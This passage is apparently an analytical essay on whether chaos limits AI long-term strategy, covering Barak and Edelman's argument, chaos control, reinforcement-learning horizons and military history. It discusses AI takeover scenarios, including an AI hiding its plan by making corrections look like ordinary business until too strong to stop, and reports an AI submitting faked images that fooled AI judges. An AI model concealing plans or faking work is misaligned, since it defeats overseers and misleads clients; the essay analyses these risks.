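Another commenter objected that chaos erases information about the starting state only in systems that stay within a limited range, whereas wealth and technology have kept growing. Barak replied that simple rules predict the steady part of such growth best, and that the rest is noise. That may be true of forecasting a whole economy, but it's less convincing for choosing what to build, because a company that finds a better chip design can profit from it for years without forecasting the economy.

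### An AI adviser and an AI chief executive

Barak and Edelman compare two ways a company could use AI to make decisions. In one, an AI adviser would simulate the effects of a decision and explain its recommendation in terms of something people can measure. It might suggest selling a product at a loss to gain market share. A human would make the decision and check the results.

An AI chief executive would choose a whole strategy, and the only explanation for it might be a vast tree of moves and countermoves, like a chess program's reason for sacrificing its queen. The company would have to follow it blindly, perhaps for years, before it succeeded. Barak and Edelman see almost no evidence that such strategies work outside games, since real events are too unpredictable. They also doubt that a sensible board would agree to one. They claim only that an AI wouldn't dominate human executives as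 chess programs dominate human players, not that it would be a worse chief executive than a human.

Barak and Edelman add that checking an answer is usually easier than finding it. Undergraduates can learn quantum mechanics, which took many generations of scientists to discover. A human executive might likewise follow an adviser's reasoning without being able to produce it. But by their definition, nobody can assess a long-term strategy with confidence in advance. An adviser could argue persuasively for a bad plan, and the executive might not find out for years.

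One commenter argued that a human chief executive would be a bottleneck. Jeff Bezos could read perhaps 1,000 pages of reports a day, while an AI running Amazon could take in, by the commenter's rough guess, 30 million times as much information. If the human executive relies on AIs to digest all of it, then either a leader who could absorb more would do better, or the AIs are in effect setting the strategy. In the second case, the company has combined short-term AIs into a long-term planner. This seems the most serious objection to the comparison, because a leader could gain from knowing more about the present without seeing further into the future.

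The humans also need their own AIs to stay loyal. Barak and Edelman think long-term goals are unlikely to emerge from short-term training unless they help with the training task. For example, GPT-3, an early language model, could have made its later words easy to predict by writing "blah" over and over. It didn't, because its training rewarded it for predicting each word separately, in text that people had written. A commenter replied that developers may create longer-term goals by accident. If they discover weeks later that an AI has faked its results, and train it not to, it may learn to cheat only in ways that nobody will ever notice.

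### Swedish test scores

For evidence about people, Barak and Edelman use a study by Dal Bó and colleagues, which looked at the tests Swedish men took when they enlisted in the army. The scores below are in standard deviations above the average for all the men tested.

| Occupation | Average score | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530 |
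| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568 |
| Heads of companies with 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679 |
| Heads of companies with 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Heads of companies with 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |

Politicians and company heads score lower than doctors, although most of them earn more. Barak and Edelman argue that if quick information processing were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scores, about three standard deviations above the average.

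The Swedish scores could not have shown that, because they run from 1 to 9 with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, so even a perfect score is only two standard deviations above the average. The comparison with doctors is also doubtful. Medical schools choose students largely by their grades, so doctors' high scores may reflect how people get into medicine more than how much intelligence helps them in the job.

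The table also gives some evidence against Barak and Edelman's reading. Heads of larger companies scored higher, and larger companies presumably involve more people and longer plans. Another analysis of the same Swedish data, which a commenter cited, found that heads' scores rose steadily with their companies' assets, though the effect was modest.

Leaders also need qualities other than intelligence. AI Impacts points out that if companies have to trade intelligence off against something like charisma, their heads will have lower intelligence scores even if intelligence always helps. Suppose success depends equally on sixteen unrelated things, including intelligence, charisma, contacts and several kinds of luck. The most successful 0.1% of people would then average about 0.84 standard deviations above the mean in intelligence, almost exactly the Swedish figure for heads of large companies,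 even though each extra point of intelligence helps as much as the one before. Someone who was average in the other fifteen would need intelligence about twelve standard deviations above the mean to join the top 0.1%.

No human is that intelligent, so the Swedish data can't show whether the gains would continue that far. Barak accepted in the comments that something might change at an IQ of 1,000, but saw no evidence for it. The essay compares minds to computers. Any computer above a certain threshold can run any program, limited only by its memory and speed. Barak and Edelman think humans passed a similar threshold with language, and that large groups of people with good tools can now do what no individual could. But a commenter pointed out that two computers that can run the same programs may still differ enormously in speed. Edelman conceded that the evidence about chief executives might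 be the weakest part of the essay.

### Good rules of thumb are hard to find

AI Impacts accepts part of the argument but disputes Barak and Edelman's suggestion that long-term decisions need less skill because simple rules work as well as anything else. It objects that finding those rules and knowing when to use them can be difficult. In its view, each extra bit of intelligence helps less as a system becomes more chaotic, but the skill needed to reach the best possible performance doesn't have to fall.

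Even a small benefit from intelligence can matter in long-term strategy. A company following the simple rule "keep some cash in reserve" still has to decide how much to keep, and a better answer might save it in a crisis. AI Impacts also notes that people are bad at many things that don't seem inherently unpredictable. It therefore thinks humans with short-term AIs probably couldn't compete with a superintelligent one.

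### Learning from distant rewards

Barak and Edelman give a second reason to expect AI to be weaker at long-term strategy, which is that it's hard to train. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions and learns from rewards. Suppose the only reward comes after H steps, and each step has a probability p of leading to a dead end. The chance of reaching the reward is then

(1 − p)^H

If an untrained system has a 5% chance of making a mistake that ends the attempt at each step, it reaches the reward in 60% of attempts at a 10-step task, but in only 0.6% of attempts at a 100-step task. At 1,000 steps it would almost certainly never succeed, and so would have nothing to learn from. A company also can't go back to an earlier decision and try a different one, the way a chess program can go back to an earlier position and try a different move.

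Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, found a much milder effect in a simple task. They trained networks to label handwritten digits, with an immediate reward for each correct label. They then made learning harder by having the training method credit each reward to earlier labels as well, over a horizon of roughly h steps. With a longer horizon, more irrelevant actions share the credit, so the training signal becomes noisier. Hilton and colleagues calculated that its variance is approximately

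Σ + Π(h + 1/h − 2)

Here Σ is the noise in the task itself and Π reflects the noise from crediting the wrong actions. The second part disappears when h is 1 and grows almost in proportion to h when h is large. The experimental results roughly matched this, although the fit was worse for short horizons and large networks. The number of examples needed for 99% accuracy rose almost linearly as h increased to 256.

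Doubling a long horizon would therefore roughly double the training needed. But in the dead-end example, doubling the horizon from 100 steps to 200 cuts the chance of a reward from 0.6% to about 0.004%. *Elastic Horizon* (2026), a paper on training AI agents, still cites the milder result as a guide to how the amount of training needed grows.

The two results are compatible. The digit task has no dead ends, because each new digit is independent of the previous answers and the reward always arrives. Hilton and colleagues acknowledge that they left out exploration, the search for actions that earn any reward at all. Their other results suggest that harder tasks can require much more training. A network of a given size needed about 2,000 times as much training for the video game Dota 2 as for the digit task with the shortest horizon, and they think the game's longer horizon may help explain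 this.

Real strategies also take time to play out, so an AI can't practise thousands of ten-year plans without a simulator, and nobody has an accurate simulator of politics. But it may not need to practise whole plans. Language models learn a good deal about how wars and companies develop by learning to predict text. One commenter argued that most long-term planning consists of short pieces of reasoning about distant events, and that an AI could learn this kind of reasoning from short tasks.

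### What AI has achieved since 2022

Barak still referred readers to the essay in a 2023 post on the blog Windows on Theory. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* later argued similarly that large social systems are too complex for any mind to understand and control perfectly. It accepts that AI could still help win battles and elections, which may be enough for a takeover.

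AI has meanwhile become much better at long tasks whose results people can check. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test based on real freelance projects. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *AI打工大排行* (2026), describes 240 projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, which took professionals a median of 11.5 hours each. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work. The best AI succeeded on 2.5% of projects in October 2025 and 16.1% by July 2026.

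Longer projects were not reliably harder for the AIs, although programming tasks that take people longer usually are. Some of the improvement by July came from a second AI that inspected the work like a demanding client and sent it back for correction. This method works only if the second AI can recognise a good result.

These gains are consistent with Barak and Edelman's argument. By their definition, a hundred-hour project is still short-term if a client can judge the finished work, and they expected AI to become very good at such tasks. The same goes for long mathematical proofs that a computer can check. But AI still falls short in this kind of work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met its standard for employees.

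The freelance test also suggests that checking short-term work can be harder than Barak and Edelman assumed. When AI judges replaced the human ones, they overestimated GPT-5.5's success by a factor of nearly three. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked images of a 3D model, which a judge could detect only by opening the 3D model. Humans who rely on short-term AIs to compete with a long-term one would need to catch such tricks routinely.

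There is much less evidence about open-ended strategy. In the Vending-Bench test, an AI runs a simulated vending-machine business and tries to finish with as much money as possible. The website Agentpedia reports that Claude Fable 5's best final balance was $5,680, slightly less than the older Claude Opus 4.8's $5,787. Yet Fable 5 succeeded on almost twice as many freelance projects as Opus 4.8, though with a budget three times as large. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) adds that Fable 5 did best on Vending-Bench at "high" effort, not at the maximum setting.

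This is roughly what Barak and Edelman would predict, since a model that was much better at checkable work was no better at running a business. But the difference in balances is under 2% and could easily be luck. A vending machine may also leave little room for clever strategy, and success with one is weak evidence that a model could run a large company. Tests with real businesses have barely begun. The Cognitive Revolution's *Welcome to AI in the AM* presented what it called the first AI-run retail store in April 2026. A fair test of the essay's two companies would give both the same AI engineers and let them compete for years, but AI-run businesses are too new for that.

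## Can fast correction replace long-range prediction?

A tightrope walker can't predict which way the rope will sway in ten seconds, but can still cross by correcting each wobble as it starts. Several critics of the pinball argument think most strategy works like this. If they are right, an AI could carry out a long plan with only short-range forecasts, as long as it kept measuring and adjusting.

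People often sum up the idea with a line from the physicist Freeman Dyson's book *Infinite in All Directions*: "All stable processes we shall predict. All unstable processes we shall control." The line is Dyson's summary of a talk that the mathematician John von Neumann gave in Princeton around 1950. People often credit the wording to von Neumann himself, but Today in Science History's *Unstable Quotes* traces it to Dyson's book.

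As Dyson remembered the talk, von Neumann expected computers to find the places where the atmosphere was unstable, so that a small push there could send the weather in any direction people wanted. Aeroplanes would release smoke to change how much sunlight the air absorbed, and could stop a hurricane by cooling a patch of air before it began to rise. Dyson thought the plan failed because the atmosphere is chaotic, and a small push usually moves a chaotic system from one unpredictable path to another.

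Von Neumann's own writing gives prediction a larger role than the saying does. In his 1955 essay *Can We Survive Technology?*, he wrote that the main difficulty in controlling the climate was predicting the effects of an intervention in detail. He expected science to solve that problem soon, but he didn't suggest that control could work without prediction.

### Holding a chaotic system in place

Dyson's objection applies to a single push. A series of small pushes, with a measurement before each one, can make a chaotic system behave regularly, as Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990) showed in *Controlling Chaos*. Their method relies on unstable periodic orbits, which are repeating patterns that a system would follow forever if it started exactly on one. In practice the slightest disturbance grows and the system wanders away. A chaotic system typically has infinitely many of these orbits, and the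 method, known as OGY after its inventors, works as follows:

1. Record the system's behaviour and choose an unstable periodic orbit that gives a useful result.
2. Make small changes to something adjustable, such as a voltage, and measure how they shift the system near that orbit.
3. Wait until the system comes close to the orbit by itself.
4. Adjust the voltage just enough to bring the system back towards the orbit, then measure again and repeat.

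The operator doesn't need to know the system's equations, because the recordings supply everything the method uses.

*The control of chaos* (Boccaletti, Grebogi and colleagues, 2000) illustrates the method with the logistic map, a rule that turns a number x between 0 and 1 into rx(1 − x). When r is 3.8, the sequence is chaotic. Its simplest unstable orbit is the single number x* = 1 − 1/3.8, or about 0.7368, which the rule leaves unchanged. Near x*, each step multiplies any deviation from x* by about −1.8, so the number lands on the other side, almost twice as far away. Starting from 0.740, the sequence runs 0.731, 0.747, 0.718, 0.769, 0.675, 0.834, 0.526.

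To hold the number at x*, the operator changes r at each step by

Δr = r(2x* − 1)(x − x*) / [x*(1 − x*)] ≈ 9.28(x − x*)

The number is 0.0032 too high at 0.740, so the operator raises r by 0.029, less than 1%. The next number is 0.73676, and the error falls to 0.00008. A second change to r, of less than 0.001, cuts the error below a ten-millionth.

The formula works only close to x*. In *Noise-induced failures of chaos stabilization*, Khovanov, Khovanova and McClintock (2003) switch on the control when the number is within 0.01 of x*. If the number visited every part of its range equally often, that would happen about once in 40 steps. If the operator waited until the number was within 0.001, the changes could be a tenth as large, but the wait would be about ten times as long.

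Random disturbances can also push the number outside the window. Each adjustment removes nearly all the error, so an escape takes a single disturbance of about 0.01 or more. If the disturbances follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.002, this happens about once in 1.7 million steps. With a standard deviation of 0.004, it happens about once in 80. Khovanov and his co-authors also tested a gentler method that leaves 80% of each error in place. With this method, an escape develops over several steps, so an operator can recognise it early and counteract it.

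After an escape, the operator has to wait for the number to return. Ott and his co-authors consider the method effective only if escapes are rare.

Researchers have since controlled chaos in lasers, chemical reactions, a magnetic ribbon and a rabbit's heart, all small systems that an experimenter can measure and adjust at will. In 2000, Boccaletti and colleagues still described controlling patterns spread over space, such as turbulence, as an open question.

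### Steering towards a target

Chaos can also make a system easier to steer. In *Using chaos to direct trajectories to targets* (1990), Troy Shinbrot, Ott, Grebogi and Yorke showed that a small, well-chosen push can send a chaotic system to a chosen state, even with a little noise or small errors in the model. This technique is called targeting. In one simulation in *Using chaos to target stationary states of flows* (1992), a system that would typically have taken 10^10 units of time to come near the chosen state got there in about 10 with small pushes. Shinbrot, Ditto and colleagues reported the first experimental demonstration in *Using the sensitive dependence of chaos (the "butterfly effect") to direct trajectories* (1992).

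Under Lorenz's doubling rule, adding 0.001 to a starting number of 0.2 moves the ninth number from 0.4 to 0.912. But to land within 0.01 of that target, someone must know the starting number to within about 0.00002, because their measurement error also doubles nine times. If they can measure and adjust the number at every step, they only need to measure it to within 0.005.

Steering a distant outcome with a single push therefore takes as much precision as forecasting that far ahead. The boxed AI would need this precision in its single remark.

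The best-known practical example is ISEE-3, a NASA spacecraft that studied the solar wind and then flew to Comet Giacobini–Zinner in 1985. daviddarling.info's *ICE (International Cometary Explorer)* calls it the first spacecraft steered by chaotic control. From June 1982, controllers used 15 small burns to steer it through regions where the pulls of the Sun, the Earth and the Moon nearly balance. In these regions, a small change in speed greatly alters the later path.

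The same account reports that ISEE-3 had very little fuel left, but this seems to be wrong. Drew Ex Machina's *ICE* (2015) says 75% of the original 91 kg remained, and The Christian Science Monitor's *NASA craft to rendezvous with a comet* reported at the time that there was enough for a more ambitious mission. The route also required more than tiny course corrections. HyperPhysics' *Comet Giacobini-Zinner* lists 37 burns and five passes by the Moon, one of them within 120 km of its surface. ISEE-3 is still a good example of how instability can reduce the effort needed to steer a system, but its controllers knew the law of gravity, could track the spacecraft, and had no opponent.

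### What pinball experts do

Heninger's pinball calculation follows a ball that nobody touches for 12 bounces. Gwern replied that the calculation therefore doesn't limit how well anyone can play. Both describe expert players catching the ball on a flipper, then aiming for a ramp that scores points and returns the ball to the flippers. Heninger concedes that this makes for "a pretty boring game". Gwern says experts can keep a ball in play this way until they are too tired to continue.

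Heninger and Gwern agree about how experts play, and Gwern is right that the calculation limits prediction rather than scores. Heninger's remaining point is that experts succeed by keeping the ball out of the chaotic part of the table. A strategist can do the same only if there is a predictable route to the goal. Gwern adds that someone who badly wanted a high score could ignore the rules and move the ball with a magnet, or open the machine and change the score.

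Gwern also argues that a system that is very sensitive at some points must be very insensitive at others, so a controller can concentrate on avoiding the sensitive ones. That is true of many systems, including Lorenz's 1963 equations, where errors hardly grow from some states, but not of all. In the doubling rule, small errors double at every step, whatever the current number is.

### Speed, precision and strength

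Gwern's most useful claim is that speed of control, quality of prediction and strength of intervention can substitute for one another. A short calculation shows by how much. Suppose a controller can measure a system to within δ, takes a time τ to respond, and can undo an error no larger than A. If errors grow at a rate λ, control works roughly as long as δe^(λτ) is less than A, which means that

τ < (1/λ) ln(A/δ)

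This is the earlier horizon formula, with the largest acceptable error replaced by the largest error the controller can undo. Chaos now limits how long the controller can wait before each correction, rather than the length of the plan.

If the Lyapunov time is one second and the controller can undo errors ten times larger than its measurement error, it has to respond within 2.3 seconds. A controller that took 23 seconds would need measurements a billion times more precise, corrections a billion times stronger, or a combination of the two. Speed is therefore more valuable than precision or strength when a system is unstable enough.

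Fast shaking can keep a pendulum balanced upright without any measurement. In Kapitza's pendulum, a single-rod version of the shaken double pendulum described earlier, a motor shakes the support of a light rod up and down. A weight at the top of the rod stays upright if the support's top speed exceeds √(2gl), where l is the rod's length and g is the acceleration due to gravity. With a 20 cm rod and a support that moves 1 cm either way, about 32 shakes a second are enough. This works because someone already understood this particular instability and had a motor strong enough to counter it.

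A tokamak is a fusion reactor that uses magnetic fields to hold a ring of very hot gas, or plasma. If the plasma starts to drift, it can hit the wall within milliseconds, so controlling it takes measurement as well as speed. In 2022, DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center reported that a neural network had controlled the plasma in a Swiss tokamak by adjusting 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second. It held the plasma's position and shape without predicting every swirl inside it. Forecasts still help. In 2024, Princeton researchers reported an AI controller that could forecast one kind of instability up to 300 milliseconds ahead, early enough to avoid it.

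The same trade-off appears in economics. In 2021, Antony Millner and Daniel Heyen modelled someone who must keep adapting to changing conditions and pays a cost for each change. They found that better short-range forecasts can be worth much more than better long-range ones, even if changing course is expensive and the distant future is very uncertain.

Suppose, in a simple version of the problem, that the penalty is x² for being off target by x and 10y² for changing position by y, and that future penalties matter as much as present ones. The best policy then gives the conditions expected k periods ahead a weight proportional to 0.73^k. Conditions ten periods away count for about 4% as much as present conditions, because there will be many chances to adjust before they arrive.

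### From a toy model to a hurricane

In 2022, Takemasa Miyoshi and Qiwen Sun tested von Neumann's hope on Lorenz's 1963 equations. The solution of these equations circles one of two centres, tracing a shape like a butterfly's wings, and switches from one wing to the other at irregular times. Miyoshi and Sun wanted to keep the solution on one wing.

They treated one run of the equations as the real weather and gave the controller only inaccurate measurements of it. The controller made several forecasts from slightly different starting states. If any crossed to the other wing, it compared that forecast with one that stayed and used the difference to choose a small push. Pushes of less than 3% of the measurement error were enough. Control worked better when the forecasts looked further ahead, so foresight had value even with constant correction. In 2023, Sun, Miyoshi and Serge Richard used a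 similar method to make extreme events rarer in a model with 40 variables.

The real atmosphere is far larger, and a small push may not have enough time to grow. Lorenz estimated that differences in large weather patterns double in about three days, so a push made ten days ahead, near the limit of useful forecasts, would grow only about tenfold. Smaller disturbances grow faster, but their effect on a particular storm is harder to forecast.

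To change the temperature of a region by 1°C after ten days, a controller might therefore have to start with a change of 0.1°C. Cooling all the air above an area 1,000 km square by 0.1°C means removing about 10^18 joules, roughly what the world's power stations generate in three days. The same area receives that much energy from the sun in about an hour, so von Neumann's idea of redirecting sunlight with smoke made more sense than cooling the air directly. But the smoke would still have to cover a vast area at the right time.

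It can also be hard to tell whether an intervention worked. Between 1962 and 1983, the US government's Project Stormfury tried to weaken hurricanes by dropping silver iodide into them. Winds fell by 10–30% on four of the eight days when aircraft seeded a storm. Researchers later found that hurricanes often weaken in the same way without seeding, and that they contain too little supercooled water for seeding to work.

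Cloud seeding has a better record on a small scale. In Idaho in 2017, researchers seeded clouds from an aircraft, and radar showed snow forming in lines that matched the aircraft's zigzag path. This is good evidence that people can trigger snow in suitable clouds, but not that they can steer a storm. A Japanese government programme aims to make extreme wind and rain controllable by 2050.

Gwern suggests controlling the damage instead of the hurricane. A government could gradually change taxes and insurance rules so that fewer people live on exposed coasts. This requires a forecast decades ahead, but only that hurricanes will keep coming, which is easy to predict.

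### Would it work on a society?

Feedback control needs frequent measurements, a good model of what a small push will do, pushes that are fast and strong enough, and time to correct mistakes. Societies meet these conditions unevenly.

A company can track its sales by the hour, and a campaign can run a poll every day. Other measurements arrive late, and correcting from them can be worse than not correcting at all. Suppose a shower is one degree too hot and someone adjusts it each time by the full error shown in the latest reading. If the reading is up to date, one adjustment is enough. If each reading is two adjustments old, the error runs 1, 1, 1, 0, −1, −2, −2, −1, 1, 3, 4, and the swings keep growing.

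Smaller adjustments can prevent this, though they take longer to work. The alternative is to forecast what the error will be when the correction takes effect. Alsing, Gavrielides and Kovanis (1994) do this in *History-dependent control of unstable periodic orbits* for systems that change too quickly for the OGY method, calculating each push one or more cycles ahead. A change in interest rates can take a year or more to affect inflation, so central banks also set rates partly by forecasts. Feedback reduces the foresight a planner needs, but the planner still has to forecast at least as far ahead as the delay.

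An AI could shorten only part of that delay. If a government takes a month to choose a policy and the public takes a year to respond, an AI that decided instantly would cut the wait from thirteen months to twelve. In a cyberattack or a battle, decisions take up a larger share of the total time, so thinking faster helps much more.

A good model of how a system responds to small pushes is harder to get. The OGY method builds one from data on a system that keeps returning to nearly the same state, which societies rarely do. *Exogenous Versus Endogenous for Chaotic Business Cycles* (2015) applies the method to a mathematical model of an economy. The chaos in the model comes from a logistic map with r at 3.8, and small changes to r when the map's value is near 0.7368 make the economy settle into a regular cycle. No real economy is known to have a single parameter that can be used to control it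 this way.

A planner can still learn a lot from small trials. A company can test a thousand advertisements and keep the best one without knowing why it works. But people may respond differently once they notice that someone is trying to influence them. Voters who discover who paid for the stories they have been reading may turn against the cause those stories supported, and more of the same stories would then hurt it.

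Each correction also gives people another chance to notice the plan. If each secret intervention independently has a 1% chance of exposing it, 100 interventions have a 63% chance. An AI that relied on feedback would need less foresight than one that relied on a single remark, but it would have to stay hidden for much longer. It could reduce the risk by making its corrections look like ordinary business, or by pursuing goals that people openly approve of until it was too strong for them to stop.

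Finally, some mistakes can't be corrected. When noise pushes the logistic map away from its target, the operator can wait for it to come back. A company can recover from a bad product, and a party that loses an election can usually run again. But plotters whose coup fails may be dead or in prison the next day, and an AI whose plan is discovered may lose its access to computers before it can respond. A planner can use feedback to prepare for an irreversible step and decide when to take it, but has to predict its outcome.

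## How have wars been won when plans failed?

Feedback lets a planner correct small errors, but in war an enemy tries to make them larger. Commanders have had to cope with poor foresight for centuries, so military history offers some evidence about how a side can win without predicting far ahead.

### Why simple things are hard in war

In *On War* (1832), Carl von Clausewitz used the word "friction" for the many small difficulties that make real war differ from war on paper. "Everything is very simple in War, but the simplest thing is difficult," he wrote. He compared it to the journey of a traveller who expects an easy ride of four or five hours before nightfall. The next station has no fresh horses, the road is hilly and darkness falls, and the traveller ends up glad to find a bed at all. Any of the thousands of people in an army can cause a delay.

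These delays often don't average out, because many plans have to wait for the slowest part. Suppose an attack needs 20 columns of troops in position, and each has an independent 10% chance of arriving an hour late. The attack then has an 88% chance of starting late.

Clausewitz also distrusted information, since most of the reports that reach a general are uncertain or false. The military historian Martin van Creveld gives the example of Waterloo, where Napoleon's communications with Marshal Grouchy failed and Grouchy's corps spent the day of the battle marching to and fro instead of fighting. Historians still can't fully explain how this happened.

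In *Clausewitz, Nonlinearity and the Unpredictability of War* (1992), the historian Alan Beyerchen argued that Clausewitz understood nonlinear systems long before scientists had a theory of them. In a linear system, effects are proportional to their causes, and the whole is the sum of its parts. War is nonlinear because one lost message can decide a battle, and each side's actions depend on the other's. Clausewitz wrote that passion, chance and reason all influence war, and he compared it to an object suspended between three magnets. Beyerchen pointed out that a pendulum released over three magnets moves chaotically.

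The comparison doesn't prove that war is chaotic too. *War Is the Storm* (2022) goes further than Beyerchen by placing complexity at the core of Clausewitz's theory, but like Beyerchen's work, it interprets a book and doesn't test the theory on real wars.

In the 1990s some American officers hoped that sensors and computers would remove most of the uncertainty in war. Barry Watts, an analyst and former US Air Force officer, disagreed. He traced friction in war to the limits of human minds and bodies under stress, to gaps between what commanders believe and what is true, and to the nonlinearity of combat. He also drew on Hayek's argument about dispersed knowledge. The 1991 Gulf War supports his view. The American-led coalition had satellites and controlled the air, but its target list at the start of the war included only two Iraqi nuclear sites, and inspectors later found more than twenty.

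Watts also held that a side needs only to suffer less friction than its enemy, not to eliminate it. He suggested comparing how quickly each side makes decisions and how many workable options it has left. An AI that never tired or panicked would avoid some human causes of friction, but it could still be wrong about the enemy.

### Practices that need less foresight

Helmuth von Moltke, who led the Prussian general staff from 1857 to 1888, held that no plan extends with certainty beyond the first contact with the main enemy force. But he planned in great detail what he could predict. His staff prepared railway timetables for moving the army to the frontier, partly because a mistake in the first deployment was almost impossible to correct. Once the army was deployed, he expected to improvise.

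Prussian officers developed what armies now call mission command, in which a commander sets the aim and leaves the means to the officer on the spot. An officer sent to take a bridge that the enemy has blown up can look for a ford instead, but only if the officer knows that the aim is to get the army across the river. This uses local knowledge and saves the time needed to ask for new orders.

It also lets subordinates upset the commander's plan. In August 1870 Moltke's subordinates started battles with the French at Spicheren and Wörth before he intended to fight. The Germans won both, partly because nearby units marched towards the sound of the guns, but they suffered heavy losses.

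Commanders also hold troops in reserve. Suppose a general has eight battalions, the enemy will attack one of two mountain passes, and it takes six battalions to hold a pass. The general can put two at each pass and keep four between them to reinforce whichever is attacked. This works if the two at that pass can hold out until the four arrive. Splitting the battalions evenly would leave both passes too weak, and putting six at one pass would work only if the general guessed correctly. With a reserve, the general doesn't have to predict where the attack will come, but does have to recognise it and react in time.

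John Boyd, an American fighter pilot, described combat as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting (working out what the observations mean), deciding and acting. The cycle resembles feedback control, except that the opponent is going through a cycle too. If one side is faster, the other keeps responding to a situation that has already changed.

Boyd drew partly on the Korean War, in which American F-86 pilots usually beat MiG-15s that could climb faster. He credited the F-86's wide view and responsive controls. Many American pilots were also better trained, so the example is weak evidence for the cycle itself. Boyd considered orientation the most important step, and acting quickly is little help to someone who has misunderstood the situation.

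### Small forces against large empires

In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues that Hernán Cortés, Francisco Pizarro and Afonso de Albuquerque conquered far larger populations with small forces, mainly through better technology and strategy. He uses their conquests to criticise a model of military takeover that he considers simplistic, in which a group must have more power than the rest of the world combined before it can take over.

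Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with around 500 soldiers. The governor of Cuba had authorised him to explore and trade, not to conquer, and Spaniards knew very little about the Aztec empire. On the way to the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, he learned that many of the Aztecs' subjects and neighbours hated them. The city-state of Tlaxcala fought him at first, then became his most important ally. He entered Tenochtitlan and took its ruler, Moctezuma, hostage.

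In 1520 the governor sent a larger Spanish force to arrest Cortés. He left the capital, defeated that force and persuaded most of its men to join him. But while he was away, the officer he had left in charge massacred Aztec nobles at a festival, and the city rose against the Spaniards. They lost hundreds of men as they fled. Cortés could recover only because Tlaxcala took him in. The following year he besieged the city with 13 small warships, built for the lake around it, and an army that was about 98% native allies.

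Pizarro had more of a plan. In 1532 he invited the Inca ruler Atahualpa to a meeting, where he and 168 men ambushed Atahualpa's attendants and captured him, much as Cortés had taken Moctezuma. But Pizarro could not have planned the civil war that Atahualpa had just won, which left many people willing to help the Spaniards against him.

Afonso had the clearest long-range plan. Portugal wanted to control the Indian Ocean's trade by holding a few ports, and he usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers to take them with. He captured Goa in 1510, lost it within months and retook it later that year with local help. He took Malacca in 1511 but failed at Aden in 1513, where his men's scaling ladders broke. He could keep the same aim after these setbacks because it depended on geography, which was easy to predict, and because his ships could carry his men away after a defeat.

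Disease helped the Spaniards greatly. Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520 and killed Moctezuma's successor within months. An epidemic, possibly also smallpox, probably killed the Inca emperor whose sons then fought the civil war. Kokotajlo replies that disease played no part in Afonso's victories, so it can't be essential to such conquests. But Afonso seized ports and left the large inland states alone, so his victories are weak evidence of what the Spaniards could have done without disease.

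Historians have also questioned how much credit the conquerors deserve. Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), stresses that native allies did much of the fighting and that capturing a local ruler was already a common Spanish tactic. Ross Hassig argues that the Tlaxcalans used Cortés for their own ends as much as he used them. Camilla Townsend gives more weight to Spanish steel, horses and ships. Spanish accounts make the question harder to settle because, as Gardiner observes in *The Aztec Empire*, they present the conquest as a just war. Cortés wrote his letters to the king partly to excuse his disobedience, so he had good reason to make lucky improvisations look like foresight.

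If Restall and Hassig are right, the conquests are weak evidence that a small group can outfight a united society, and better evidence that it can join an existing conflict and end up in charge. The Tlaxcalans had sensible reasons for their alliance, but they could not foresee that Spain would rule Mexico for three centuries.

### Sedan, May 1940

Germany defeated France in 1940 although France had more tanks. Turn Zero's *Adapt the Doctrine, Not Just the Kit* (2026) notes that the French spread their tanks thinly among the infantry, while the Germans grouped theirs together. The main German force drove through the Ardennes forest and reached the river Meuse at Sedan on 12 May. French commanders expected it to wait several days for artillery, but General Heinz Guderian's corps crossed the next afternoon, relying mainly on bombers instead.

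Guderian's staff had rehearsed the crossing in a war game and, because time was short, reused its orders with new dates. Guderian was also lucky. He had arranged for aircraft to attack the French guns in continuous waves, but his superior, Ewald von Kleist, ordered a single heavy raid instead. Kleist's order arrived too late, so the air force followed Guderian's plan, and it worked. That evening a false report of German tanks behind the lines caused panic in a French division, hours before any German tank had crossed the river.

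The Germans had not agreed what to do next. On 17 May Kleist ordered Guderian to stop, and Guderian offered to resign. He then got permission for a "reconnaissance in force" and used it to keep his main force moving. His tanks reached the Channel on 20 May. Karl-Heinz Frieser argues in *The Blitzkrieg Legend* that the German leadership had never planned a lightning war and that officers like Guderian largely improvised one. The French could not respond in the same way. On 16 May their commander told Winston Churchill that they had no strategic reserve.

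Prediction still mattered in Germany's defeat of France in 1940. In *Strange Victory* (2000), Ernest May gives much of the credit to German intelligence. In war games before the attack, an intelligence officer played the French commanders and had them react slowly, as the real commanders later did. The Germans needed to predict only that the French would send their best forces into Belgium and take days to recognise their mistake, not how the whole campaign would unfold.

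### Napoleon in Russia

Napoleon was the most successful general of the age when he invaded Russia in June 1812. He had more than 400,000 men and about three weeks' food, and expected a decisive battle near the border. The Russians retreated instead. Heavy supply wagons fell behind on poor roads, thousands of horses died, and he lost much of his army to hunger, disease and desertion before the first great battle. About 100,000 men reached Moscow in September. Napoleon waited there five weeks for a peace offer that never came, and most of the remaining men died or were captured during his retreat.

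Improvisation could not save an army that was about 900 km from the border and had no way to replace its horses. But the disaster was partly predictable. Armand de Caulaincourt, Napoleon's former ambassador to Russia, had warned him in 1811 that the tsar would retreat deep into the country rather than make peace. The forecast was right, but Napoleon didn't believe it. A planner who judged such advice better could have avoided the disaster without predicting details such as which wagons would break down.

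### The gambles few people remember

Pánfilo de Narváez, whom the governor of Cuba had sent to arrest Cortés, led an expedition into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, of whom four survived. A decade later, Hernando de Soto lost about half of his roughly 600 men in the same region and died there. Both commanders were experienced and bold, but far fewer people know their stories than know Cortés's.

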